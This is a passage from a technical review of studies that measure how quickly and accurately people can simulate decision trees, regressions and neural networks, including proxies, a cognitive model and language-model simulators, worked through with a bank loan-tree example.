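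The type of question mattered about as much as the rules themselves. Simulation was fastest in all six experiments and counterfactual questions were slowest in all but one, where verification took longest. The regressions imply that if people got 90% of simulation questions right, they would get between 62% and 86% of the counterfactual ones right, depending on the experiment. Lage and colleagues think that people first simulated the model and then did the extra reasoning on top. (The longer times also include reading a suggested answer and a proposed change, which simulation questions don't have.)

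The number of terms in each conclusion came closest to affecting accuracy. Each extra term lowered the odds of a correct answer by 11 to 13%, but this effect was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Features that slowed people down might still cause errors if people had to hurry. In pilot studies, Lage and colleagues asked participants to answer quickly or within a time limit, and accuracy fell sharply because participants preferred guessing to leaving a question unanswered.

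Participants also rated how hard each question was on a scale from 1 to 5, and the ratings mostly followed the response times. Each new concept added about 0.2 points to the rating, and each new rule added about 0.05. Ratings could therefore be a simpler alternative to timing, but Lage and colleagues warn that the two measures may agree because of how Mechanical Turk pays. Workers earn a fixed amount per study, so they may rate slower questions as harder because those questions lower their hourly pay.

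### Counting operations

Decision sets have concepts and rules, but most other models don't. To compare different kinds of model, Slack and colleagues counted the operations a computer performs when it runs a model on one input. They rewrote the prediction code from a standard software library in plain Python and recorded every arithmetic step and yes/no check as it ran.

For a decision tree, each question on the path takes three operations. The program looks up a value, checks whether it has reached a leaf, and compares the value with the threshold. At the end of the path there is one more lookup and one more check. For the lopsided tree described earlier, with inputs a and b, this gives:

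```
operations = 3 × questions on the path + 2

a = −80, b = 200:   3 × 5  + 2 = 17
a = −64, b = 115:   3 × 10 + 2 = 32
```

Among trees, the operation count ranks cases exactly as the number of questions on the path would. It is more useful for comparing different kinds of model, since a logistic regression has no path to measure. It can still mislead there, because it treats looking up a number and multiplying −218 by 0.2 as one operation each, although a person needs far longer for the multiplication. It also includes the check for a leaf, which a person looking at a drawing of the tree hardly notices.

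Slack and colleagues tested the count with 1,000 people on Prolific. Each participant worked with a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network. The researchers trained the models on invented datasets with two, three or five inputs, so knowledge of the subject couldn't help anyone. They made the datasets simple enough for every model to reach 100% accuracy on test data, which left the models differing only in how easily people could use them. The bank faces the same situation when its trees tie.

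Participants first worked out the model's output for one input. Then they saw the same input with one value slightly changed and had to give the new output. The researchers balanced the questions so that people would score 50% on either task by guessing at random, and 50% on the second by assuming that the small change made no difference. They analysed answers from the 930 people who got a simple addition problem right and said at the end that they had made a full effort.

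| | Correct on the original input | Correct on the altered input | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

The tree did significantly better than the other two models on every measure. Logistic regression beat the neural network on altered inputs, but its small lead on the original inputs was not statistically significant. On altered inputs, people using the network did not do detectably better than guessing.

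The percentages overstate how easy all three models were to simulate. If everyone who couldn't work out the original input guessed, and half of those guesses were right, then only about 54% of participants simulated the tree, 27% the logistic regression and 20% the network. Researchers usually class logistic regression as readable, but on this estimate roughly three in four participants couldn't run it by hand, even with a worksheet that spelled out each step.

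Participants in Slack and colleagues' experiment spent much less time on the altered inputs than on the original ones, for all three models. Counterfactual questions were the slowest in the alien experiments, but those experiments timed a different task. Participants met a new alien with each question and had to work out everything from the beginning. Slack and colleagues asked about a change right after the participant had worked through the same model, and for the logistic regression and the network they also displayed the participant's earlier calculations. A loan officer who has just refused an applicant and is asked "what if I paid off half my balance?" has also just worked through the original case, and would probably answer faster than the alien experiments suggest.

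The network's poor result on altered inputs is understandable because changing one value affects nearly every later sum. With a logistic regression, participants can correct one product and adjust the total. The network's page showed the old calculations but had no blanks for new ones, so participants who wanted to redo the sums had to do it elsewhere.

Before the study, Slack and colleagues registered predictions that people would take longer and make more mistakes as the operation count rose. Response times did rise with the count. Accuracy clearly fell for the decision trees but showed no clear trend for the other two models. One reason may be that their counts covered a narrower range. Another is that some people probably never understood the worksheets, and their mistakes would have hidden any effect of the count.

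The networks were by far the slowest to simulate, sometimes taking a participant more than 30 minutes. The researchers suspect these people kept going because they feared losing their payment. Someone doing this at work would probably have stopped. The researchers had already dropped a planned dataset with ten inputs after pilot studies because it would have taken too long.

Participants consistently failed with the largest networks. Slack and colleagues suggest that people may struggle with any model that needs more than 100 operations, but say they can't be sure because only the networks were that large. The operation counts for logistic regressions and networks didn't overlap, so the study can't separate the effect of more operations from that of a different kind of model.

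How the models were displayed also affected these results. The tree was an ordinary flow chart, and participants could follow one path and ignore the rest. The logistic regression and the network were worksheets with a blank for every step. Slack and colleagues concede that a link between time and operations is perhaps not surprising when people have to perform each operation on the page. They also suggest that people simulated the regression and the network about equally well because the two worksheets looked so similar.

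A different worksheet could have changed the times without changing the models. In the logistic regression shown in the paper, one of the five weights is zero, but the worksheet still had a line for multiplying by it. Leaving that line out would have saved participants a multiplication and an addition. The study is therefore stronger evidence about flow charts and worksheets than about trees and regressions in general.

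### Control policies as trees and networks

Researchers have also timed people on control policies, which are models that choose one action after another as a situation changes. A policy might decide when a car should brake or change lanes, for example. Engineers usually train neural networks for this by reinforcement learning, in which the program tries out actions and receives rewards for good results. Some researchers train decision trees instead, and time people to show that the trees are easier to follow.

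In *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) tested policies for a standard exercise, moving a cart to keep a pole balanced on it. They showed 15 people a policy as a tree, as a list of rules, and as a neural network, and asked what each would do in five situations. People finished significantly faster with the tree and the list than with the network. The order from fastest to slowest was nearly the same for all participants: the statistic comparing their rankings was 26, out of a maximum of 30 for a study of this size.

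The network in this comparison was much easier to work through than a real one. Silva and colleagues had simplified its weights and removed the non-linear steps so that people could do the arithmetic without too much frustration. When they showed participants the full network after the study, people consistently said they would have given up on that version. The difference in speed between the tree and a network that engineers would use is therefore probably larger than the study measured.

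Paleja, Silva and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Personalized Apprenticeship Scheduling*, got a similar result with policies for assigning tasks to workers. They trained a tree-structured network on the decisions of human schedulers, then converted it into an ordinary tree with one yes/no question at each node. People found the trees significantly easier to simulate than a neural network and checked the trees' decisions more quickly.

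*Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* tested harder policies, which set a car's acceleration and choose its lane. The leaves of these trees contain small formulas instead of fixed answers. In a similar tree for landing a spacecraft, for example, one leaf sets the main engine to 2.1 times the craft's angle plus 0.2. A person simulating such a tree has to answer its questions and then do some arithmetic. Even so, the 34 participants worked out the tree's outputs more accurately and significantly faster than the network's. This held for both road layouts, a multi-lane ring road and a stretch of Interstate 94 in Michigan.

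A tree can take fewer steps to simulate than a network of the same size, because a person answers only the questions on one path through the tree but uses nearly all of the network's weights. The worksheet that Slack and colleagues reproduce for a network with two inputs has 18 multiplications and seven sums, and a person must do all of them for every input. A tree with 18 questions could give an answer after three or four. The policy studies show that people are faster with the trees they tested than with the networks. They don't show how much of the difference comes from the number of steps, the kind of steps or the layout, because the models differed in all three.

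Later work on readable policies has focused less on comparing response times. *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022) used a small questionnaire to measure how accurately and quickly people could predict a robot's behavior from logical rules. Participants did better than chance, but the researchers describe the study as minimal and call for a more rigorous one.

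In *ReShap*, Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026) extended the simulation task to policies for video games such as Ms. Pac-Man. They trained a neural network to play the game, fitted readable models to imitate it, and asked people to work out the next action by hand from the readable model. The task did not include a competing model, so it can't show whether people would have been faster with a different one.

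A neural network first reduces each image the policy receives to 16 numbers, which the readable model then uses. Participants could compare one of these numbers with a threshold as easily as they could compare a credit card balance with a limit in the bank's trees. But the numbers may mean nothing to the person using the tree, whereas a loan officer understands what a balance is. You couldn't detect this problem from response times, because people can follow a short tree quickly whether or not they understand its inputs.

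### The same model in a different form

Layout mattered in the pilots for the alien experiments, as it did in the study by Narayanan and colleagues. Even putting each rule's conclusion before its conditions rather than after affected response time and accuracy. Lage and colleagues used the layout with the highest accuracy and satisfaction throughout, so their results don't show whether new concepts would still slow people down more than extra length in a worse layout. In a long block of text, for instance, people might find it much harder to skip the rules they don't need.

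The driving study also tested the effect of how a model is presented. Besides the tree and the network, participants received the tree's rules as written paragraphs, one for each leaf, which the researchers thought might help people who had never seen a decision tree. People were also faster with the paragraphs than with the network, and the paragraphs did not differ significantly from the tree in speed, accuracy or how readable people found them. This suggests that the tree's advantage over the network didn't come only from the drawing. The tree and the paragraphs may still differ, because a study of 34 people could easily miss a moderate difference. A tree with many leaves would also need many paragraphs, and the reader would have to find the right one.

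Some participants in the same study also saw a picture of the traffic around the car, which the researchers expected to make the models easier to read. The picture didn't make a significant difference. People who saw it took slightly longer with the tree and the paragraphs, perhaps because they had one more thing to look at. They were faster with the network, but the study was too small to rule out chance.

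A larger study did find that form mattered. *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021) describes an experiment in which 231 people on Mechanical Turk predicted a program's decisions using a tree, computer code or a text explanation. On average, people with the tree scored 2.5 points higher than those with the text, and people with the code scored 1.4 points higher than those with the text. Both differences were statistically significant. The scores reflect correct predictions, so they don't show which form was fastest.

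The participants still preferred to use the text, even though they performed worse with it. In the alien experiments, by contrast, people's ratings had mostly agreed with their response times. People who knew more about computer science leaned further towards trees and code. To choose a layout, the bank should time its officers and check their answers on each tree in the form they will use at work, rather than ask them which layout they like.

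## Estimating simulation effort without a new study

The bank can't run a timing study for every tree that a training program produces. To narrow the list, it needs to estimate effort without recruiting new participants. It can compute a proxy from each tree, run a program that imitates a person's reasoning, or have a language model answer the questions in place of people.

### Four proxies for one small tree

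Lage and colleagues used four proxies in their 2018 experiments. Mean path length is the average number of questions an input passes through. The mean number of distinct features per path counts each feature once, even if the path uses it several times. The number of nodes counts every question and outcome in the tree, and the number of features used counts every distinct feature in the tree.

Here is the loan tree from the beginning with one more question added:

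```
Card balance above 50% of credit limit?
├─ no  → approve
└─ yes → Last missed payment under 12 months ago?
         ├─ no  → approve
         └─ yes → Card balance above 80% of credit limit?
                  ├─ no  → approve
                  └─ yes → refuse
```

Suppose that 60 applicants in 100 leave at the first question, 25 leave at the second and 15 reach the third. The proxies are then:

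```
mean path length           = 0.60 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.15 × 3 = 1.55
distinct features per path = 0.60 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.15 × 2 = 1.40
number of nodes            = 3 questions + 4 outcomes       = 7
number of features used    = balance, last missed payment   = 2
```

The second figure is lower than the first because the last question returns to the balance, which the officer has already looked up. Both are averages over applicants, so they would rise if more applicants had high balances, even though the tree would still have seven nodes and two features. Lage and colleagues computed their proxies on the same 1,000 validation inputs for every model.

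Each proxy tracks a different part of the work. A longer path means more comparisons, more distinct features mean more values to find in the file, and more nodes mean a bigger drawing to search. In Lage and colleagues' quizzes, trees with more features also came with a longer list of values, because the list included every feature in the tree. None of the four proxies reflects how hard a single question is. An officer who divides $3,000 by $5,000 and compares the result with 50% does more work than one who reads off a number of months, but each step adds one to the path length. Like the operation count, these proxies stay the same when the layout changes.

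### The best tree by one proxy, ranked by another

This table adds four more invented trees to the one above, which is Tree 1, to show how far the proxies can disagree.

| | Mean path length | Distinct features per path | Nodes | Features used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree 1 | 1.55 | 1.40 | 7 | 2 |
| Tree 2 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 9 | 4 |
| Tree 3 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 7 | 3 |
| Tree 4 | 1.90 | 1.00 | 11 | 1 |
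| Tree 5 | 1.80 | 1.80 | 5 | 2 |

Tree 2 has the shortest paths, because nine in ten applicants reach a decision after one question and the rest after three. But it ranks fourth on number of nodes and last on features used. Tree 5 has the fewest nodes and ranks third on path length. Tree 4 asks about only one feature, so it ranks first on both feature counts, but it has the most nodes.

Lage and colleagues tested this on their 1,500 decision trees and on 250 neural networks for a fourth dataset. All the models had passed an accuracy threshold. For each pair of proxies, they treated one as the true human score, found the best model by that score, and looked up its rank by the other proxy. A rank of zero meant that both proxies chose the same model.

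Some of the ranks were large, so optimizing the wrong proxy could have placed the best model far down the list. The amount of disagreement also depended on the dataset. One dataset was artificial, with two features that allowed a simple but less accurate model, two that allowed a more accurate but complicated one, and two that were pure noise. Its pattern of disagreements differed greatly from those of the real datasets. Lage and colleagues conclude that it is hard to design artificial data for testing proxies, since nobody knows in advance what makes a model readable.

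The bank can run the same test on its own trees in a few minutes. If the same tree scores best on all four proxies, the bank doesn't have to choose between the proxies, though all four could still mispredict how quickly people can simulate the tree. If different trees score best, the bank can time people on just those trees.

People's response times have not settled on one proxy either. When Lage and colleagues used them to guide the search for a model, the search on the mushroom data ended at a tree with the fewest nodes and the shortest paths. On the income data it ended at a tree with the fewest features. With seven and nine participants, that difference could partly be chance. Lage and colleagues also cite a 1999 article by Nada Lavrač about doctors who preferred longer trees to shorter ones, a preference that all these proxies would get backwards. (Preferring a tree is not the same as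 following it quickly, of course.)

### A few inputs with the right measure

A study with people can cover only a handful of inputs, so its result is noisy. A proxy computed on all the inputs avoids this noise but may measure the wrong thing. To compare these two kinds of error, Lage and colleagues again treated one proxy as the true score and found the model that scored best on it. They then recomputed the same proxy on a small sample of inputs and checked where that model ranked. On every dataset, the right measure on a small sample could beat the wrong measure on all the inputs, though the neural networks needed larger samples than the trees.

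For example, suppose path length determines how long an officer takes with each of the invented trees, so Tree 2 is the best choice. If the bank measured path length on only eight random applicants, Tree 2 would come out ahead of Tree 1 about 80% of the time. With 30 applicants, that would rise to about 97%. These figures assume that an applicant's path through one tree is unrelated to her path through the other. Counting nodes involves no sampling error, but it would always lead the bank to choose Tree 5, which is only third on path length.

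This supports asking people about a few inputs, but it doesn't show that a few people are enough. In the simulation, each input had an exact value, such as a path of three questions, whereas real response times also vary from person to person, as the Mechanical Turk pilot showed. The sampling result for decision trees also depends on only two of the proxies, since a tree has the same number of nodes and features whichever inputs the researcher draws.

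### CoXAM, a program that imitates the reader

A proxy describes the model but not the person simulating it. *Rules or Weights?* (Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tries to include both with a cognitive model, a program that goes through the steps a person might take and has some of the same limits on memory and attention. The program is called CoXAM (Cognitive XAI-Adaptive Model, where XAI stands for explainable AI).

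CoXAM imitates someone predicting the output of a small neural network. The person has a readable model that approximates the network, either a decision tree ("Rules") or a logistic regression ("Weights"). The person either sees this model on the screen or has to remember it.

To find out how people approach this, the researchers asked 24 undergraduates to think aloud while they worked. From the recordings they identified seven strategies, three for simulation and four for counterfactual questions. The simulation strategies were:

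- approximate calculation, in which people multiply the larger values by their weights and roughly add up the results
- feature attribution, in which they skip the arithmetic and go by an impression of which high or low values favour which answer
- tree traversal, in which they start at the top of the tree and compare one value with one threshold at a time

To answer counterfactual questions, people worked backwards with the weights, adjusted an attribute by intuition, moved a value across one of the tree's thresholds, or repeated a change they had made earlier.

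**Memory.** CoXAM stores what a person has read as chunks, small records such as "alcohol: weight 90". Each chunk has an activation, which is higher if the person used it often and recently:

```
activation = ln(sum of 1/√(seconds since each use)) − mismatches + random noise
```

The mismatches are details of the chunk that differ from what the person is trying to recall. The program can recall a chunk only if its activation is above a retrieval threshold. Suppose a person used one weight twice, 4 seconds ago and 100 seconds ago. Before noise is added, its activation is ln(0.5 + 0.1), or −0.51. Another weight, which she used only once, 100 seconds ago, has an activation of ln(0.1), or −2.30. If her threshold is −1, she remembers the first weight but not the second.

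A tree takes many chunks to remember, while a weight takes only one. In CoXAM, following a tree means retrieving the attribute, the threshold and the next node for each question, then the outcome at the end. A path with two questions therefore takes seven retrievals. If each one succeeds nine times in ten, the whole path succeeds only 48% of the time. Someone who forgets one weight can still make a reasonable guess from the others.

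**Choice and decision time.** Each simulation strategy produces some evidence for one answer. CoXAM converts this evidence into a choice and a decision time with a drift-diffusion model, which psychologists often use for quick decisions. Evidence builds up noisily over time, and the person answers when the total reaches a boundary. A more distant boundary means a more careful decision.

```
chance of the favoured answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−2 × boundary × evidence / noise²))
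mean decision time = (boundary / evidence) × tanh(boundary × evidence / noise²)
```

Here tanh is a curve that rises from 0 towards 1. For approximate calculation, the evidence is the size of the total divided by the sum of the sizes of its parts. If three attributes contribute +3, +2 and −1, the evidence is 4/6, or 0.67. If they contribute +3, −2 and −0.5, it is 0.5/5.5, or 0.09. With the noise set at 1, the formulas give:

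| | Boundary of 1 | Boundary of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear case (evidence 0.67) | 79% in 0.9 s | 94% in 2.6 s |
| Close case (evidence 0.09) | 55% in 1.0 s | 59% in 4.0 s |

Extra care is worthwhile in the clear case, but in the close case it takes three more seconds and improves the odds by only four points.

For a tree, the evidence is the sum of the distances between the applicant's values and the thresholds on her path. This seems a doubtful choice, because another question on the path can only increase the sum, so under the formula a longer path makes people more certain and shortens their decision time. The program partly makes up for this by adding reading time.

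CoXAM adds one second for every item a person reads and two seconds for every mental calculation, figures based on earlier psychology experiments. It also answers at random 5% of the time, to allow for slips.

**Choosing a strategy.** CoXAM assumes that people weigh the chance of being right against the time it takes:

```
value = chance of a correct answer − price of a second × expected seconds
```

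People differ in how much accuracy they would give up to save a second. In the simulations of the wine task with the explanation in view, feature attribution was right 75.5% of the time and took 11.2 seconds, while tree traversal was right 72.1% of the time and took 8.7 seconds. Switching to tree traversal would therefore lower accuracy by 3.4 percentage points and save 2.5 seconds, which makes sense for anyone who would give up more than about 1.4 points to save a second.

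People don't know these figures when they start, so the researchers trained a small neural network by reinforcement learning to choose the strategy, the amount of effort and which attributes to consider. They first trained it on four other datasets, as a stand-in for a participant's past experience.

### What people did with rules and weights

The main study had 340 participants from Prolific, after a comprehension test excluded another 300. Each participant answered 40 simulation questions and 40 counterfactual ones, half of them with the explanation visible. Rawshan and colleagues report 27,600 trials in total, although 340 people answering 80 questions each would give 27,200. Participants saw only rules, only weights, or a mixture. The labels were "Type 1" and "Type 2" rather than names like "edible" and "poisonous", so that prior knowledge wouldn't help.

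| Correct simulation answers | Rules | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms, explanation in view | 78.7% | 65.6% |
| Wine, explanation from memory | 63.9% | 72.3% |

Rules worked better for mushrooms and weights for wine, but the two rows come from different conditions. People did better with weights on wine when they had to remember the explanation. With the tree in view, people in the rules group got 74.8% right on wine, and Rawshan and colleagues report no clear difference from the weights group. People also did better with weights on counterfactual questions about wine, by 43.6% to 26.8%. An officer with the bank's tree on her desk can see it as she works, as the people in that rules group could, so the wine result is little reason to replace the tree with a worksheet.

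The researchers suggest that rules did well on mushrooms because the relationships in the mushroom data were less linear, which suits a tree, and because the mushroom tree had two fewer outcomes than the wine tree. The explanations agreed with the network on only 90% of the cases, so even a participant who followed the tree perfectly would have scored only 90%.

The study also tested complexity by giving some participants a tree with two levels of questions or a regression with three weights, and others a tree with three levels or a regression with six weights. The difference had no significant effect on the accuracy of their answers. The larger versions are clearly harder by the proxies, and people may well have taken longer over them, but the analysis covered only whether their answers were right.

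### How well CoXAM fits, and how little it shows about time

Rawshan and colleagues tuned CoXAM to each participant's 40 simulation answers by adjusting the noise, the retrieval threshold and the penalty for each second spent. They then compared it with simpler predictors. One used the readable model's output, with an allowance for random mistakes. Another, nearest neighbours, predicted each answer from the most similar earlier cases.

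The measure of fit is the negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a program gives a higher probability to the answers people chose. For comparison, the last row adds a score that the researchers leave out. Tossing a coin for 40 answers scores 40 × ln 2, or 27.7.

| | Wine, rules | Wine, weights | Mushrooms, rules | Mushrooms, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoXAM | 18.9 | 19.9 | 20.7 | 21.5 |
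| Readable model's own output | 26.8 | 28.0 | 21.7 | 37.0 |
| Nearest neighbours | 29.7 | 30.1 | 24.0 | 28.1 |
| Tossing a coin | 27.7 | 27.7 | 27.7 | 27.7 |

CoXAM has the best score in every column, but some of its competitors did worse than a coin flip. It typically gave a participant's actual answer a probability of about 58 to 62%. When the scores included a penalty for the number of adjustable parameters, the plain decision tree beat CoXAM for participants who used rules on the mushroom data.

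CoXAM is better at reproducing group averages. Across twelve combinations of dataset, explanation and viewing condition, its simulation accuracy correlated with people's at 0.91, with a typical error of 1.8 percentage points. For counterfactual questions, the correlation was 0.72 and the typical error 5.5 points. But the researchers had tuned the program to the same people's answers, so these figures don't show how well it would predict results for a new tree. *CoAX* (Lim, 2026) describes a related program, for a different kind of explanation, that also fitted people's simulation answers better than simple predictors did.

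There is no evidence yet that CoXAM predicts response times. Rawshan and colleagues say they wanted only a rough account of how time differs between strategies, and they never compare the simulated times with their participants' times. The simulated times run from about 8 to 12 seconds, with tree traversal always the fastest. That order agrees with the studies in which people worked faster with trees than with networks, but it also depends on the one- and two-second allowances and on the doubtful formula for a tree's evidence. The bank couldn't yet use the simulated times to plan staff hours, but it could use CoXAM to guess where officers will go wrong. The researchers recommend CoXAM for this kind of early exploration, followed by a user study.

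### Language models in the participant's place

A language model is easier to set up than CoXAM because nobody has to work out people's strategies first. *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) used language models as simulators to compare ways of explaining text classifiers, such as one that predicts a person's occupation from a short biography. The concept-based explanations described patterns inside the classifier with lists of typical words and gave each pattern's importance to the prediction.

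A ConSim test has three phases:

1. In the initial phase, the simulator model reads a description of the task and may get an explanation of the classifier as a whole.
2. In the learning phase, it sees example texts with the classifier's outputs, and possibly an explanation of each output.
3. In the evaluation phase, it gets new texts and has to predict the classifier's outputs, with no explanations, because these could give away the answer.

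The score is the share of correct predictions. Researchers can repeat the test with and without explanations to see how much each explanation method helps. Poché and colleagues treated each experimental setting as a vote, and ranked the methods by how often each one beat the others.

The bank's officers have the whole tree and can work out its output step by step, whereas the simulator model here has to infer the classifier's behavior from examples and descriptions.

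Using language models as simulators makes it affordable to test many settings. Poché and colleagues ran 24,560 settings with GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, for about $7, while Lage and colleagues had estimated around $1,000 for one run of their procedure on Mechanical Turk. The rankings of explanation methods were consistent across several language models, but Poché and colleagues describe the simulators as an approximation that can justify later human studies, not replace them.

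### Simulators that ignore the explanation

A follow-up found that the simulators could score well without using the explanations much. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the ConSim tests with four newer language models and more kinds of explanation. It also included a baseline where the simulator model saw only the task description and the category names, with no examples of the classifier's behaviour and no explanations.

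On several datasets, this baseline scored above 0.7. The researchers had chosen the test texts so that the classifier was wrong about half of them. A simulator that simply gave the true category every time would score 0.5. To reach 0.7, it also has to match at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes:

```
0.5 × 100% + 0.5 × 40% = 70%
```

The simulator model had no examples of the classifier making a mistake, so the same texts were presumably hard for both models. Adding explanations improved the scores, but only slightly compared with how much the scores varied between settings. One of the four language models, Llama-3.1-8B, showed the opposite pattern.

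Bad explanations could score as well as good ones. For biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist category with words such as "D.D.S." and "teeth", while another used "Ph.D." and "Professor" as evidence against the category. Both methods scored 0.712 on these occupations. Explicitly telling the simulator model to imitate the classifier generally lowered its scores.

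Poché and colleagues conclude that the simulators mainly solved the classification task themselves, although they don't claim that the explanations had no influence. Explanations helped most where the task was hard, such as telling anger from annoyance. If the bank asked a language model to predict its tree's decisions, the model could easily judge the loans itself too. It could predict approval for applicants who look creditworthy and be right most of the time without following the tree.

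The 2025 study had tried to prevent this by replacing the category names with labels such as "Class_1", so that the simulator model had to learn what each label meant from the examples and explanations. But an explanation can reveal a label's meaning directly. To show this, the follow-up added an explanation that only named the category, such as "surgeon" next to "Class_0". It contained no information about how the classifier worked, yet it beat every real concept method.

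The researchers recommend including this baseline in future tests, using several language models, choosing tasks that the simulators can't solve from general knowledge, and testing more of the cases that the classifier gets wrong. Their simulators had at most 15 billion parameters and didn't reason step by step. A larger model might follow the explanation more carefully, but it would also be better at solving the task without the explanation.

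Invented rules, like those in the alien experiments, would keep prior knowledge from helping, but the scores still couldn't replace response time, because ConSim counts only correct answers. An ordinary program follows both a five-node tree and a 2,047-node tree without error, and a language model that came close to this would score nearly the same on both. The model's running time wouldn't help much either, since it depends on the hardware and on how much text the model writes.

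### Calibrating an estimate against people

Some researchers check language models against people before relying on them. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (2023) rates language models by how often they agree with human simulators. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) compares people's and language models' yes/no answers on the same items. These checks cover which answer people would give, so a researcher interested in effort would have to run a similar check on how many seconds people would take.

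Simulated participants can be misleading even when their results agree with people's in overall direction. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) reports that, depending on the language model, up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in human samples became significant in simulated ones. A bank could therefore conclude from simulated participants that its officers would be clearly faster with one of two trees, when they are equally fast with both. *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), which compared simulated and human ratings in a study of how people update their beliefs, concludes that researchers still need human data to estimate the size of an effect.

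The bank could calibrate a proxy with one small study. Suppose officers average 14 seconds on a tree with a mean path length of 1.5, and 22 seconds on one with a mean path length of 3.5. That is 4 seconds per question plus 8 seconds for everything else, so a tree with a mean path length of 2.5 should take about 18 seconds. If the bank times its officers on such a tree and they take about 18 seconds, it has some reason to trust the estimate for similar trees in the same layout. If they take 30, path length leaves out something that slows them down, perhaps a question that requires division. Virgolin and colleagues fitted a formula with several such quantities to people's answers.

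With more than two timed trees, the bank could compare all four proxies this way and keep the one that best predicts the times of trees left out of the fitting. It could run the same test on CoXAM's simulated seconds.

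## Choosing among accurate models by measured response time

A calibrated proxy could cut the bank's list to a few trees worth timing. The 2018 procedure of Lage and colleagues gets to a choice without a proxy. It uses people's response times to decide which model to test next, so it needs times for only about ten models out of several hundred. It has six steps:

1. Set a minimum accuracy.
2. Train many different models and keep those that reach it.
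3. Time people on one of these models.
4. Use the times so far to predict how long each untested model would take.
5. Time people on the untested model with the best chance of being fast.
6. Repeat steps 4 and 5 until ten models have times, then choose the fastest.

This is a form of Bayesian optimization, a family of methods for finding the best value of something that takes a lot of time or resources to measure. In the 2018 procedure, each measurement is a user study. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) ranks Bayesian optimization methods among those that need the fewest measurements. Researchers also use them to tune neural networks, where each measurement requires training a network.

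### Accuracy as a gate

Lage and colleagues state the goal as finding the model M that maximizes

```
p(X|M) × p(M)
```

where X is the data. The first factor, the likelihood, is high when M predicts the data accurately. The second, the prior, usually expresses what a researcher believes about models before seeing any data. Here it expresses how easily people can simulate M, and it is proportional to the model's average HIS. A computer can work out the first factor cheaply, but the second requires people.

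The likelihood depends on the model's error rate, which is 1 minus its accuracy. A loss function with two settings, ε and β, converts the error rate into a penalty:

```
p(X|M) = (1/Z) × exp(−C × loss)

loss = 0                              if error ≤ (1 − β)ε
loss = (error − (1 − β)ε)² / (4βε)    if error is between (1 − β)ε and (1 + β)ε
loss = error − ε                      if error ≥ (1 + β)ε
```

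C sets how heavily the loss counts, and Z is a scaling constant. With ε at 0.25 and β at 0.2, the two boundaries are 0.20 and 0.30. Three models would then get these losses:

| Error | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.18 | 82% | 0 |
| 0.25 | 75% | (0.25 − 0.20)² / (4 × 0.2 × 0.25) = 0.0125 |
| 0.35 | 65% | 0.35 − 0.25 = 0.10 |

A model with 99% accuracy would have a loss of 0, the same as the model with 82%. As accuracy falls below 80%, the loss rises slowly at first and then linearly with the error.

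In principle, a model just below 80% accuracy could be chosen if people simulated it quickly enough. Suppose the cap in the HIS formula is 60 seconds. Tree P is 82% accurate and takes 24 seconds, so it scores 36. Tree Q is 75% accurate and takes 15 seconds, so it scores 45. If C is 10, Q's likelihood is exp(−0.125), or 0.88, times P's. Multiplying Q's score by that factor gives 39.7, which is higher than P's 36, so Q is chosen. If C is 100, the factor falls to 0.29 and Q's weighted score to about 13, so P is chosen.

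The cap can change the winner too. With a cap of 300 seconds, the scores are 276 for P and 285 for Q, and at a C of 10, P now wins by 276 to about 252. The cap was meant to exclude outliers, but in this formula it also affects how many seconds a point of accuracy is worth.

Lage and colleagues avoid the problem by discarding every model below the accuracy threshold. The remaining models all have a loss of zero and therefore the same likelihood, so the product ranks them in the same order as their average HIS.

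A NeurIPS reviewer of the paper by Lage and colleagues asked whether the likelihood was necessary. The reviewer found the loss function hard to follow and doubted that a prior based on response times meant much as a probability. The reviewer suggested that it might be simpler to require a minimum accuracy and then look for a good response time. In their experiments, Lage and colleagues did only this. The probabilities would matter only if a researcher allowed models below the accuracy threshold, and the researcher would then have to justify the values of C and the cap.

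The accuracy threshold is easy to adapt, since Lage and colleagues allow any measure of a model's quality to replace accuracy. For example, the bank could limit the expected cost of wrong loan decisions, which would weight a default differently from a lost customer.

### Filling the candidate set

For the runs with people, Lage and colleagues used two public datasets. One describes about 8,000 mushrooms by 22 features, and the model predicts whether each is edible or poisonous. The other covers about 20,000 people from a census, and the model predicts whether each earns more than $50,000 a year. They balanced the categories, so guessing would score 50%.

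| | Best validation accuracy with a tree | Threshold | Trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 100% | 95% | 500 |
| Census | 83% | 80% | 500 |

They drew the training settings at random to get a variety of trees. The maximum depth ranged from 1 to 7 levels, and each leaf had to contain at least 1, 10 or 100 training cases. They also varied how many features were available at each split and whether the program used the best split or a random one. They then removed leaves wherever this didn't lower accuracy on validation data.

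The researchers set the thresholds slightly below the best accuracy to get enough different trees. A 95% threshold suits an experiment, but it allows trees that misclassify one mushroom in twenty even when another tree gets every validation case right. The procedure might choose one of the worse trees because people can follow it a second faster. On the census data, the chosen tree could be up to three percentage points less accurate than the best. For the bank, a three-point difference would mean 300 more wrong decisions in 10,000 applications, so it should set its own threshold based on the cost of those decisions.

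The bank should also test the chosen tree on new cases. Lage and colleagues used the validation data both to trim the trees and to apply the threshold. They didn't set aside separate test data because they weren't reporting accuracy on unseen cases. With about 8,000 validation cases, chance alone can move a measured accuracy near 80% by half a percentage point. A tree whose true accuracy is 79.5% would pass an 80% threshold about one time in seven.

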